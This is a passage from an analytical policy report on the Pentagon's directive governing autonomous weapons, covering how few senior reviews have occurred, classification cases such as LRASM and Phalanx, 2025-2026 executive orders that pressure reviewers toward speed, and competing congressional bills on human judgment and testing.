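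There is also no public sign that the Pentagon has reviewed a weapon that runs on a large language model. As of April 2026, the Pentagon was not publicly known to use any leading AI company's model inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Horowitz, by then out of government, told Schneider that he found it hard to imagine such a system passing the Pentagon's review. He knows the review's requirements well, but this is still a prediction about how strict the officials would be.

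These statements don't show whether the three officials have approved or refused a weapon since 2022, or whether the deputy secretary has waived a review. Because of the secrecy, the public also doesn't know how long a review takes, whether approvals come with conditions, or which weapons their developers have declared exempt. Some members of Congress may know more, because recent laws require the Pentagon to report to the defense committees on approvals and waivers.

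### Replicator

In August 2023 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks, who had signed the revised directive seven months earlier, announced Replicator, a program that looked likely to produce cases for senior review. The plan was to offset China's larger numbers by fielding several thousand "attritable" autonomous systems (cheap enough to lose) within two years. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the armed services, led the work.

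Hicks said that Replicator's systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons. She was right as a matter of definition, since a drone may fly itself but carry no weapon, or fire only at targets a person has picked. But the Pentagon kept many details secret. Defense Daily's *DIU Officials Outline Replicator Selection, Funding And Future Work* covers officials' reasons for withholding the names of specific platforms. Without the names, outsiders could not work out which systems needed the review.

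In February 2024, six months into the two-year Replicator program, DIU deputy director Aditi Kumar still spoke of the review as something that might not apply. DefenseScoop's *DIU consults Pentagon policy shop to move Replicator technology at ‘responsible speed’* (2024) reports her explanation of the plan. DIU was choosing existing systems that it could produce quickly in large numbers, while US commanders in the Pacific worked out how to use them. If the commanders' plans assumed more autonomy than the systems had, DIU would build it in parallel. "If DOD Directive 3000.09 kicks in and applies," she said, DIU would work with the policy office to "accelerate that review process".

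Her approach was compatible with the directive, which doesn't cover research or prototypes. A faster review can also be just as strict if officials check the same 14 points and start sooner. But a refusal is more disruptive the later the review comes. Here, officials might be reviewing software that DIU had already built and commanders had included in their plans, with a deadline of August 2025. The directive requires "sufficient" reliability without giving a figure, so a deadline could affect the result without anyone breaking a rule.

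Some of the pressure came from the commands that would use the weapons. Martin Lindsey, a science adviser at US Indo-Pacific Command, told the same conference that the Pentagon had to work out from the start how its autonomy policies fitted Replicator, and that it might sometimes have to revise its view of what was acceptable. Admiral Samuel Paparo, then commander of the Pacific Fleet, saw an advantage in being able to take more risks with uncrewed systems. That is a good argument about danger to American sailors, but it doesn't apply to the directive's concern that a weapon will hit someone it shouldn't. Paparo seemed aware of the difference, since he also said that offensive operations call for more human accountability than defensive ones.

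Replicator also shows how a weapon's class can change after purchase. Its second group of purchases included software to "enhance the autonomy and resilience" of other Replicator systems, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024). If such an update let a weapon choose its own targets, the 2023 directive would require two senior reviews unless an exemption applied. Outsiders can't check whether this has happened, because officials haven't named the weapons under review or many of the platforms.

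### How real weapons stayed outside the review

The least controversial cases are defensive. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Phalanx, Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system among weapons that have been able to select and engage targets for decades. The first version of Aegis dates from 1973. A sailor normally presses a button to fire, but the crew can set the system to launch interceptors by itself when too many missiles are coming in. Phalanx has been on Navy ships since 1980, and Horowitz notes that it has recently protected them from Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. He confirms that Phalanx needs no senior review because it is purely defensive.

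The exemption also covers newer weapons. In 2019 the Army was beginning to field active protection systems, miniature missile defenses that fit on a tank, and Scharre told Breaking Defense that the directive allowed these too. All these systems run on fixed algorithms that always give the same output for the same input, which makes them easier to test than machine learning. But the exemption doesn't require fixed algorithms, so a defensive gun that recognized missiles with a neural network could also be exempt.

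The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) is a harder case, because it is an offensive weapon. In a 2013 test off southern California, a B-1 bomber's crew launched the missile and guided it for the first half of the flight. The missile then cut contact and, according to *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill* (Markoff 2014), "decided which of three ships to attack" before it hit an unmanned freighter. Although that sounds like an autonomous weapon, DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that ran the tests, calls it "semi-autonomous" on its page *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile*. When Gubrud (2015) asked officials whether it was autonomous and therefore subject to senior review, the Pentagon eventually confirmed that it classed the missile as semi-autonomous.

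Both descriptions can be accurate. *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)*, a page by NAVAIR, the Navy's aircraft and weapons command, says the missile can use imprecise information about a target's position to "pinpoint specific targets", with less need for network links or GPS. Suppose an officer picks out a particular destroyer, which has moved by the time the missile arrives. If the missile searches the area, rejects two other ships and hits the destroyer, it has only found a target that a person selected. An officer might also select three warships sailing together as a group and let the missile choose among them, which the directive allows for a semi-autonomous weapon. But if the officer only tells the missile to look for destroyers in a certain stretch of sea, the missile selects the target. The hardware and flight path could be the same in all three cases.

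The Pentagon's label therefore depends on how crews use the missile and what its software permits, and outsiders can't see either in detail. LRASM became a formal Navy program in February 2014, 15 months after the directive was issued. If the Pentagon had classed the missile as autonomous, it would have needed senior approval or a waiver, and it might have been the first weapon to go through the review.

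A third group of weapons falls outside the senior review because a person still approves each attack. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organization, reported that the services were designing new systems this way, but that the systems would need only minor modifications to attack without human input. The Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, drones that fly alongside a piloted jet, belong to this group. Horowitz describes them as flying largely by themselves while the pilot oversees the use of force. ATLAS also left the decision to fire with a soldier. After the outcry, the Army added a paragraph about legal and ethical standards to its notice but didn't change the program.

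### Why was the record empty?

The decade without a review has three plausible explanations. The review may have deterred people from proposing autonomous weapons, developers may have designed or labeled their weapons to avoid it, or the services may not yet have needed a weapon that required it. More than one could be true, but each would leave different evidence. Prototypes are especially useful evidence because the directive doesn't require anyone to review them.

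| Explanation | Prototypes that choose their own targets | Internal documents |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Many, but they stop short of formal development | Engineers drop an autonomous mode, or a whole proposal, because of the review |
| Avoidance | Many, and some enter service in another class | A weapon classed as semi-autonomous attacks targets in tests that nobody selected |
| No need | Few | No command has asked for such a weapon |

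The argument that the senior review deterred autonomous weapons projects comes largely from people who wanted the Pentagon to adopt autonomy faster. In CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), the transcript of a public conversation with Allen, Horowitz called it "a huge bureaucratic lift" to get so many senior officials to approve a weapon twice. He thought the mistaken belief inside the Pentagon that the directive was a ban was also part of the deterrent. Kumar of DIU said that Replicator had relieved "a lot of our fear of getting in trouble", though she was talking about innovation in general.

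Their argument is believable, but neither Horowitz nor Allen names a weapon that somebody abandoned because of the review. The nearest thing to an example is Allen's colonel, who misread the directive. If such mistakes were the main obstacle, proposals should have increased once the Pentagon clarified the rules in 2023. The anonymous official's remark in August 2023 is consistent with this. But at the same time, the war in Ukraine was showing the value of autonomous weapons and AI was improving quickly, so an increase wouldn't prove that the clarification caused it.

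Developers can avoid the review by keeping a person in charge of each attack, which the directive encourages, or by calling a weapon semi-autonomous although it picks its own targets, which evades the directive. The LRASM case shows that the boundary is fine enough to allow such evasion, but it doesn't show that any took place. The written findings required of programs since 2023 would help to settle such cases if someone could compare them with the test records, but they would cover only exemptions claimed since then, and the original decision about LRASM is much older.

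For the earlier years, the best explanation is probably that nobody needed such a weapon. In 2019 Breaking Defense concluded that the real barrier was cultural. Its reporter had talked to officers and officials about the subject for at least eight years, and all of them wanted AI to help people rather than replace them. What officials tell a reporter isn't conclusive. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense who praised the military's people as its main advantage, also wanted adversaries to wonder "what's behind the black curtain." The AI researcher Stuart Russell, who campaigns for a ban, used that remark to argue that nobody should rely on the Pentagon's stated intentions.

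What the services bought is better evidence. They most wanted autonomy for defense against incoming missiles, where people react too slowly, and the directive exempted those defenses from the start. For attacks on distant targets, a missile like LRASM could do much of what commanders wanted while a person still chose the target. More ambitious projects were at an early stage. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that even the most advanced, such as the collaborative combat aircraft and the Navy's experimental uncrewed ships, were still in a phase that the directive doesn't cover. That is consistent with the services not having needed the review, although a program that was putting off the review would have looked the same.

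The need for autonomous weapons has since grown. Horowitz argues that Russian jamming of Ukrainian drones showed why militaries want weapons that can work without a communications link, and that US forces would face the same problem in the Pacific. In fall 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo aims for it to start operating by October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). If no reviews were recorded because the military had little need for these weapons, the number of reviews should now be rising. If the Pentagon fields large numbers of new autonomous weapons and still holds few reviews, the more likely reasons will be exemptions, waivers and labels that place weapons outside the review requirement.

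## Orders of 2025 and 2026 that bear on the limit

Between July 2025 and November 2026, President Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued four orders that affect how the Pentagon approves drones, AI and weapons. As far as is publicly known, none has changed the directive's text. One order requires the Pentagon to update the directive by early September 2026, but by early December there was no public report of a new version. The orders have put more pressure on the officials who apply the 2023 text, mainly by making it harder for them to delay or refuse.

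| Order | Main instruction | Part of the limit it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Drone memo, July 2025 | Buy small drones faster, with fewer approvals | Judge: lower-ranking officers decide on purchases |
| AI strategy memo, January 2026 | Remove "blockers" to the use of AI | Exceptions, and possibly evidence |
| Presidential memorandum NSPM-11, June 2026 | Update the directive, then review it every year | Revision |
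| Counter-drone memo, September 2026, corrected in November | Record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction" | Judge: a refusal now counts as a risk |

### Small drones

In a memo of July 10, 2025, *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, Hegseth withdrew earlier restrictions on buying and using small drones. He let colonels and Navy captains buy and test them directly, and told the services to account for the smallest models as consumable supplies, like ammunition. A colonel still can't approve an autonomous weapon, which needs approval from three senior officials unless it is exempt.

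But somebody has to notice that a drone needs those signatures. A large weapons program has lawyers and engineers to work out which class its weapon belongs to. A brigade might buy drones off the shelf and later install an update that lets them pick targets when an enemy jams them. The 2023 text of the directive applies to that brigade too, but the brigade may have nobody who knows it well. The July memo therefore left the limit as strict as before but probably made accidental violations more likely.

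### The January 2026 memo and human judgment

On January 9, Hegseth signed *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a six-page memo on how the department plans to become an "AI-first" force. The memo requires "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts, and in February the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, which had refused to accept them. Human Rights Watch then wrote in *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* that the memo had "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force.

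The memo's public text doesn't support this claim. It mentions neither the directive nor human judgment, and leaving a standing directive out of a strategy memo doesn't repeal it. The Pentagon was still citing the directive as current policy in June. The memo also has a classified annex that could support the claim, but Human Rights Watch offers no evidence about what it contains.

The group's broader worry is better founded, because the memo could weaken the limit without changing that standard. It creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and has "authority to waive non-statutory requirements". The directive is Pentagon policy, so any part of it that Congress has not also put into law is non-statutory. If the board's authority covers weapons, it is a second way to waive the directive's requirements, much wider than the deputy secretary's waiver. It is unclear from the memo whether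 the authority covers weapons, and there is no public record of the board waiving any part of the directive.

The under secretary for research and engineering, who must sign off on an autonomous weapon before development, sets up the board. The deputy secretary receives monthly reports on how fast the memo's leading AI projects deploy. So two of the officials who are supposed to be able to stop a weapon now also have the job of speeding up the military's use of AI.

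The memo is ambiguous about testing. Hegseth wants to "eliminate blockers to" a list of things that includes data sharing, hiring, and "test and evaluation and certification". This could mean removing whatever delays the tests, or treating the tests themselves as the obstacle. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which favors the second reading. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which is a general judgment about how much error to accept, made before anyone has tested a particular system.

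Under the memo, vendors should also be able to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release. That schedule would be demanding for office software, but for a weapon it would conflict with the 2023 directive, which requires new tests after changes and a new senior review after substantial ones. A developer that replaced a drone's AI model every month would have to repeat the tests every month, or somebody would have to decide that most changes were too minor to require them. The 30-day goal isn't specific to weapons, but one of the memo's seven leading projects, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, so such agents could come close to what the directive covers.

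### What NSPM-11 orders

Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5. Section 3(a) gives Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive. After that, the Pentagon must review the directive every year "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems", to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and to keep the directive consistent with the general policy in section 2.

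That policy could justify a looser directive or a stricter one. Section 2(a) calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", while Section 2(c) requires testing and requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum's definitions of these terms are fairly demanding on paper. Robustness includes maintaining performance "outside intended operating conditions", and controllability means being able to monitor and correct a system. An official who took these definitions seriously could reject a drone that worked well in the desert but failed in snow, or a missile that nobody could call back. But the memorandum, like the directive, gives no error rate.

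NSPM-11 doesn't mention the directive's standard of human judgment. It refers to human oversight once, when it criticizes America's competitors for showing little regard for it. It also orders officials to submit standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, by October 3. Common methods could make it easier to compare weapons' test results, although the memorandum allows the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to keep them classified.

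In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending. No later report of a new directive had appeared by early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued the update without publishing it. NSPM-11 doesn't require publication, and it separately provides for a classified annex on sensitive matters. But the Pentagon published both earlier versions, and contractors would find it hard to follow an unpublished rule, so a delay seems more likely. Until a new version appears, outsiders have only the 2023 text to judge whether the limit has moved.

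### Is this the first fixed schedule?

The directive's 2012 text originally had a five-year deadline for renewal, and the Pentagon's general ten-year rule led to the 2023 revision. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, therefore isn't quite right to describe the directive as "for the first time, placed on a fixed revision cycle".

As CSIS notes, the yearly interval and the explicit link to progress in AI are both new. However, section 3(a) orders only a review, so officials could comply every year by concluding that the text should stay as it is. The 2012 directive would eventually have lapsed if officials had ignored its deadline, whereas NSPM-11 attaches no consequence to a missed review. The first deadline under NSPM-11 appears to have passed without a review.

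### The targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the procedure by which military staffs find targets, choose among them and assign weapons. The Pentagon didn't publish the document, but Bloomberg saw internal documents and reported the change in June. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarizes the main points of that report. Under the existing procedure, a person starts each step, but under the new doctrine, AI could start some steps by itself while a person supervises.

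It matters a great deal which steps these are. An AI system might notice that a radar has moved and send a drone to take another look, after which an officer decides whether to attack. That would save time without delegating the use of force. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a post on a software company's blog, describes a more drastic arrangement, in which a commander monitors strikes that AI has initiated and may have only seconds to veto one. Amoussou's account doesn't go that far, and quotes a Pentagon official who assured Bloomberg that the department's AI tools don't select and strike targets autonomously and that commanders still decide on each use of force. This fits the narrower interpretation better, but only the text could settle it.

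Even the drastic version might not need a change to the directive, which covers weapon systems and probably not software at a headquarters. CSIS wants the Pentagon to close this gap by counting as an autonomous weapon any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if it runs far from the weapons it commands. CSIS favors moving quickly on autonomy, but this proposal would tighten the limit, since a targeting system could then need senior review. *Just Security* raises the related problem that AI agents that plan and carry out several steps in a row don't fit clearly into any of the directive's three classes.

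### Delay as a "risk of inaction"

Hegseth's autumn 2026 memo concerns weapons that shoot down or disable drones. The Pentagon wants them quickly because unauthorized drones keep appearing over US bases. The memo, dated September 28, requires the officials who review such weapons to treat delay as an operational risk, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). A corrected copy dated November 5 instructs senior officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

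Suppose a safety officer refuses a base's request for an automatic gun because the gun's radar confuses small drones with light aircraft. The refusal, which was meant to reduce risk, now goes on a list of risks. This is partly reasonable, because a base without defenses may lose people to a drone attack, and a safety office that took too long would seldom get the blame. But neither of Vincent's reports mentions a similar list for approvals that turn out badly. An official who has to report every refusal but no mistaken approvals has a reason to approve more weapons on the same evidence.

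The memo doesn't appear to amend the directive, but its effect may be greater because many defensive weapons are already exempt from senior review. The main remaining checks on such weapons are tests, safety reviews and legal reviews, and the memo speeds up the safety reviews without abolishing them. The task force will keep a shared store of technical data and hazard assessments for these reviews, which could improve them if a problem at one base becomes known at the others. The memo also seeks to shorten cybersecurity approvals from months to days or weeks, but only for systems that have already been tested and validated.

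Since the November correction, the military services and other parts of the Pentagon send the legal reviews to the general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. Under the first version, they sent them through a deputy general counsel for unmanned programs. The correction also removed a line about that deputy helping to coordinate a review before fielding. The change may be purely administrative, because a footnote says it removes references to the deputy's post, and the general counsel still receives every review. But the lawyer who forwards the reviews now works for an organization whose purpose is to get these weapons into use.

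### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The new command that Hegseth announced on September 30 could have a similar conflict of interest. He wants it to have "service-like authorities" to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. If those authorities included the services' powers to classify and test weapons, the command would be buying weapons, planning their use and making the first decision about whether they need senior review. The three senior officials would still be outside the command, but they could review only the weapons sent to them.

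The command's powers are not settled. A new command of this rank needs authorization from Congress, and the November 30 memo from the project's leaders sets a deadline of December 31, 2026 for discussing the proposed authorities with lawmakers. If Congress doesn't pass legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary," according to the memo. The leaders also plan to send the president their choice of commander by January 7. None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns the directive, even though its updated text would govern many of the weapons the command wants.

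The command's forerunner, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, replaced Replicator in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for the group, CSIS reports. If Congress provides close to that amount, an absence of senior reviews will be hard to explain by a lack of need for them.

### The case for a faster update

Supporters of a faster update point to the war in Ukraine, where drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. CSIS says a single small attack drone can need a team of three to six people, and jamming can cut it off from them. Autonomy would reduce the crew and let the drone finish its mission without a radio link. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman told Task & Purpose reporter Schogol that America's adversaries are developing weapons that would detect movement and fire automatically. In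 NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said new technology can make an AI policy outdated within six months.

The evidence on whether rivals have fielded fully autonomous weapons is mixed. CSIS first says that nobody has fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish, though Russia's V2U has come closest. Later it says that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". *Just Security* more carefully attributes its description of the V2U to Ukrainian intelligence and other reports. Even if the V2U does everything its makers want, a rival's willingness to use a weapon is little evidence of how often it hits the wrong target.

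Jamming is a good reason to want autonomous weapons, but it doesn't make them reliable. The Army had an equally good reason to use Patriot's automatic mode against Scuds, and the weakness in the software remained. CSIS recommends starting to experiment now in American training exercises and systematically evaluating where the weapons fail. The directive already allows this without senior review. These experiments would produce the evidence that the review requires, so they are no reason to relax it.

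### The case for caution

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed NSPM-11. He feared that a rushed update would shorten testing and lead to attacks on friendly troops or on civilians in countries that host US forces. He also pointed out that an adversary might deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing an ally's citizens, and that the ally might then close its bases or airspace to American forces. This is a strong argument for testing weapons against an opponent who tries to deceive them. Such tests take time, so officials in a hurry would be tempted to cut them.

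Gallego asked for answers by June 26 but had received none when he spoke to NOTUS, about a week after sending the letter. He told NOTUS that taking people out of the kill chain makes it easier to kill and therefore easier to go to war. Unlike the objections in his letter, better AI wouldn't resolve this one, since a perfectly accurate weapon might make war more tempting. Anyone who found it decisive would want an absolute ban on at least some weapons, regardless of how they performed in testing.

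Some of the concern comes from people who want the military to use AI. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and Project Maven, its best-known AI program, warned that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen", as quoted by PureSource News. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) covers similar concerns about testing and confidence from serving officers, including Admiral Frank Bradley of US Special Operations Command. Bradley's caution carries some weight because his command is close to the effort to field these weapons. Gallego addressed a copy of his letter to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group care of that command.

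Horowitz is less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritize reliability, and that his office wrote the current text to adapt to new technology. Commanders have a strong interest in weapons that work, but Patriot's commanders had the same interest and it did not prevent that system's failures. If the text is as adaptable as Horowitz says, the update is also less necessary.

The Pentagon has tried to calm the debate by describing its policy as stricter than it is. A defense official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", but the directive contains no such rule. CNN reported that Hegseth similarly assured senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions". Neither statement binds the people who write the update. If they added the official's human-in-the-loop requirement to the directive, it would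 be the largest tightening since 2012.

### Would yearly reviews make the limit more accurate?

A limit that depends on capability already allows for better technology, because a drone whose software improves enough can pass under the existing rule. The directive's central requirements, such as being "sufficiently robust", don't mention any particular technology, so new kinds of AI don't make them outdated. Progress in AI is therefore not in itself a reason to relax the requirements or add exemptions.

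Other parts of the directive do become outdated. Tests designed for software that recognizes tanks in photographs may miss the ways an AI agent can fail when it plans a whole attack. The definitions may also leave out new systems, as CSIS argues they already do. Yearly reviews could fix such problems sooner than the ten-year rule and could tighten the directive soon after an accident. They would also give Congress and reporters a regular date to ask what had changed.

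Yearly reviews are risky because small changes add up. If officials accepted one wrong target in 1,000 from a ground robot, and each yearly review raised that rate by 20 percent, the accepted rate would more than double in four years, though each increase would look modest. The Pentagon can amend the directive at any time, but a scheduled review gives everyone who wants an exemption a new chance each year. Section 3(a) also links the reviews to AI's "capabilities" without requiring evidence about its failures, and an AI model can become much better at finding targets while its rate of false alarms stays the same.

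The order, as written, more clearly makes the limit easier to weaken than more accurate. The Pentagon could change that by publishing each new version of the limit with a list of changes and the test results behind them. Outsiders could then compare it with the 2012, 2023 and previous year's versions. A review that added new tests for AI agents would probably make the limit more accurate, while one that exempted another class of drones and cited only the pace of AI or the actions of rivals would loosen it.

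## What Congress has required and proposed

The Pentagon wrote the directive and can rewrite it alone, as it did in 2023. A statute is harder to change because both chambers of Congress have to pass the new wording, which usually requires 60 of the 100 senators to agree to end debate. The president then has to sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber has to override a veto.

The difference is smaller in defense policy than in most areas, because Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the military, every year since 1961 (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). Lawmakers could therefore weaken a statutory limit as often as NSPM-11 requires the Pentagon to review the directive. But they would have to vote on the change, and the public could read it.

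### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

So far, Congress has mostly used these acts to find out what happens under the directive. The Congressional Research Service lists three requirements, from three consecutive acts:

- Section 251 of the fiscal 2024 act gives the Pentagon 30 days to notify the defense committees of any change to the directive, with a description and the reasons.
- Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
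- Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify the committees when it waives the senior review.

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) adds that the yearly report must include weapons that received a waiver, and that a waiver notice is due within 30 days. The notice must describe the weapon, the reasons for the waiver and how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified, though the Pentagon can add a classified annex.

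Neither source cites a public notice, report or waiver under these rules, or describes a duty to publish one. Congress passed section 251 after the 2023 revision, so the update that the president ordered in June 2026 will be its first real test. If the Pentagon has already issued that update in secret, it must explain the change to the committees. The waiver notices are the most likely of the three to become public, because a committee can more easily release an unclassified document.

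The rules also have gaps. Basumallik and colleagues worry that later yearly reports might omit a waiver that outlasts its expected duration, and they want Congress to require updates. Exemptions are probably a larger gap. An exempt gun on an uncrewed ship needs no waiver, so section 1061 doesn't apply to it. The yearly report might include the gun after deployment, if the Pentagon counts it as a lethal autonomous weapon.

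The Barrier Removal Board, created by Hegseth's January 2026 memo, could also allow the Pentagon to avoid the notices. The Congressional Research Service describes section 1061 as covering waivers "issued under" the directive. The board's power to waive requirements comes from the memo, so Pentagon lawyers could argue that section 1061 doesn't cover its waivers.

### The Senate committee's text for fiscal 2027

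In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went further with a draft of the fiscal 2027 act that, according to the committee's summary, "codifies in statute" the review process for autonomous weapons and AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and takes substantial parts from another by Mark Kelly, also a Democrat. The committee's Republican majority accepted this text.

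The draft would have the Pentagon "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. The bill that Coons and Reed introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), applies this "to the extent practicable" and demands "continuous and rigorous human oversight". The directive contains no instruction to maximize use, so an official who turns down an autonomous weapon is applying the policy. If the bill became law, a program manager could argue that the refusal also obstructed policy.

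The committee kept the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added Kelly's phrase "ultimate human responsibility". *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes his provision as a way to keep humans in authority over lethal force. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and stop it, and that fail-safe mechanisms let them take manual control. The weapon would also have to keep records of how it selected its targets.

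These requirements may be weaker than they sound. Kelly's own bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), requires supervision and the means to intervene only "when appropriate given system design". Horowitz's imagined missile, which nobody can recall after launch, could satisfy that wording because it is designed without a recall link. If the committee kept the qualification, a manufacturer could avoid the requirement by leaving out the link.

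The draft's testing requirements mostly repeat the directive's, and again set no error rate. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to ensure that weapons work "as anticipated" against adversaries who adapt. The director's office faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

The incident repository is new and could be more useful. Kelly's bill models it on the systems that airlines and pilots use to report safety problems. Units would have to report failures and near misses, including cases where a weapon selected the wrong target but didn't fire. A repository like this might have turned anecdotes about Patriot's near misses in 1991 into data before the shootdowns of 2003. But it would count only errors, not how many times a weapon could have made one, so by itself it wouldn't be enough to calculate a failure rate.

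The draft also contains an absolute ban on the Pentagon using AI or autonomy for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, however reliable the technology becomes. Unlike the similar commitment in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the ban would bind later administrations until Congress repealed it. It doesn't cover using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed prohibiting in a separate bill.

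The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it gives the department a year to update its policy and requires procedures to identify the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending each use of force. They note that the Senate draft doesn't directly address the directive's waiver, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive.

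### A performance threshold or only a procedure?

Bills from Coons and Reed, from Kelly, and from Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, each propose a way to decide when an autonomous weapon is good enough, but none sets an error rate.

The Coons–Reed bill would largely turn the 2023 review into law, including the requirement for tests to "a sufficient standard". But it would replace the three signatures with one, from the under secretary for research and engineering, who also sets up the Barrier Removal Board. The under secretary would approve a weapon before development and again before fielding, the second time after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

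In other ways the bill is stricter than the directive. Its first review comes before prototyping, and approvals expire after three years. However, it copies and broadens the 2023 exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, excusing them from the bill's rules on testing and human judgment as well as from the review. The directive's rules on testing and human judgment would still apply to these weapons, but the Pentagon could change that by itself.

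The bill comes closest to setting a performance threshold for weapons that nobody continuously monitors. The secretary of defense could exempt such a weapon after finding it "safer and more reliable" than approved alternatives under continuous human supervision. For example, if a supervised drone hit the wrong vehicle in 1 of 500 attacks, an unsupervised one would have to do better. This is a sensible standard that doesn't require choosing a number in advance, but its strictness depends heavily on the alternative. If the only supervised drone performs badly under jamming, a mediocre unsupervised one could qualify.

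The secretary would also have to notify the defense committees, any of which could object within 30 days. Courts might strike down that safeguard, because the Supreme Court ruled against this general kind of veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

Kelly's bill comes closer to a fixed threshold. Before the Pentagon could field a weapon that attacks without human supervision, the testing director would have to certify that the weapon meets the department's reliability standards. The director would also have 18 months to publish benchmarks for the reliability and robustness of AI in autonomous weapons. Outsiders would notice if the director later loosened a published benchmark, for example by allowing a weapon to mistake 1 civilian vehicle in 500 for a military one instead of 1 in 1,000. But the bill doesn't say that the benchmarks must include a pass mark, or that certification depends on them.

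Schiff's Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), keeps the three officials and both reviews. It requires the Pentagon's chief AI officer to write "concrete, testable requirements" based on the department's AI ethics principles as worded in January 2025. Defensive weapons that would fire over densely populated areas would lose their exemption, and a review would have to certify that they can "effectively distinguish" military targets from civilians. The bill doesn't specify how often they may fail.

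Under one of Schiff's rules, an uncrewed weapon that loses communications must not select and attack targets that no person has chosen, however well it performs. This would restore a rule that the Pentagon deleted in 2023 and extend it to autonomous weapons. Even a drone that could tell tanks from buses perfectly would have to leave new targets alone once an enemy jammed it. Since jamming is a main reason militaries want autonomous drones, this would be the most restrictive provision in the three bills.

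| Bill | Who approves | Performance standard |
|---|---|---|
| Coons–Reed | One under secretary, who consults the vice chairman before fielding | "Sufficient"; an unmonitored weapon must beat supervised ones to get an exemption |
| Kelly | The testing director, for unsupervised weapons | The Pentagon's reliability standards, with published benchmarks for AI |
| Schiff | Three officials before development and three before fielding | Requirements that the Pentagon would write; no new targets after communications fail |

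The fiscal 2026 act ordered a framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models but set no performance thresholds. Basumallik and colleagues find this understandable because thresholds in a statute could go out of date and be difficult to adjust. They suggest that if Congress does write detailed rules for autonomous weapons, it could have the rules expire after a year or two. That would force lawmakers to look at the rules again, but the limit would disappear if they failed to agree on a replacement. Requiring the Pentagon to publish its own thresholds, and its reasons for each change, would avoid both problems, and Kelly's benchmarks are a step toward this.

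### Where the fiscal 2027 bill stands

The Senate committee approved its draft on June 10 by 18 votes to 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. On July 14, a motion in the full Senate to move toward debating the bill fell short of the 60 votes it needed, with 50 in favor and 46 against, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). The House passed its own version that month.

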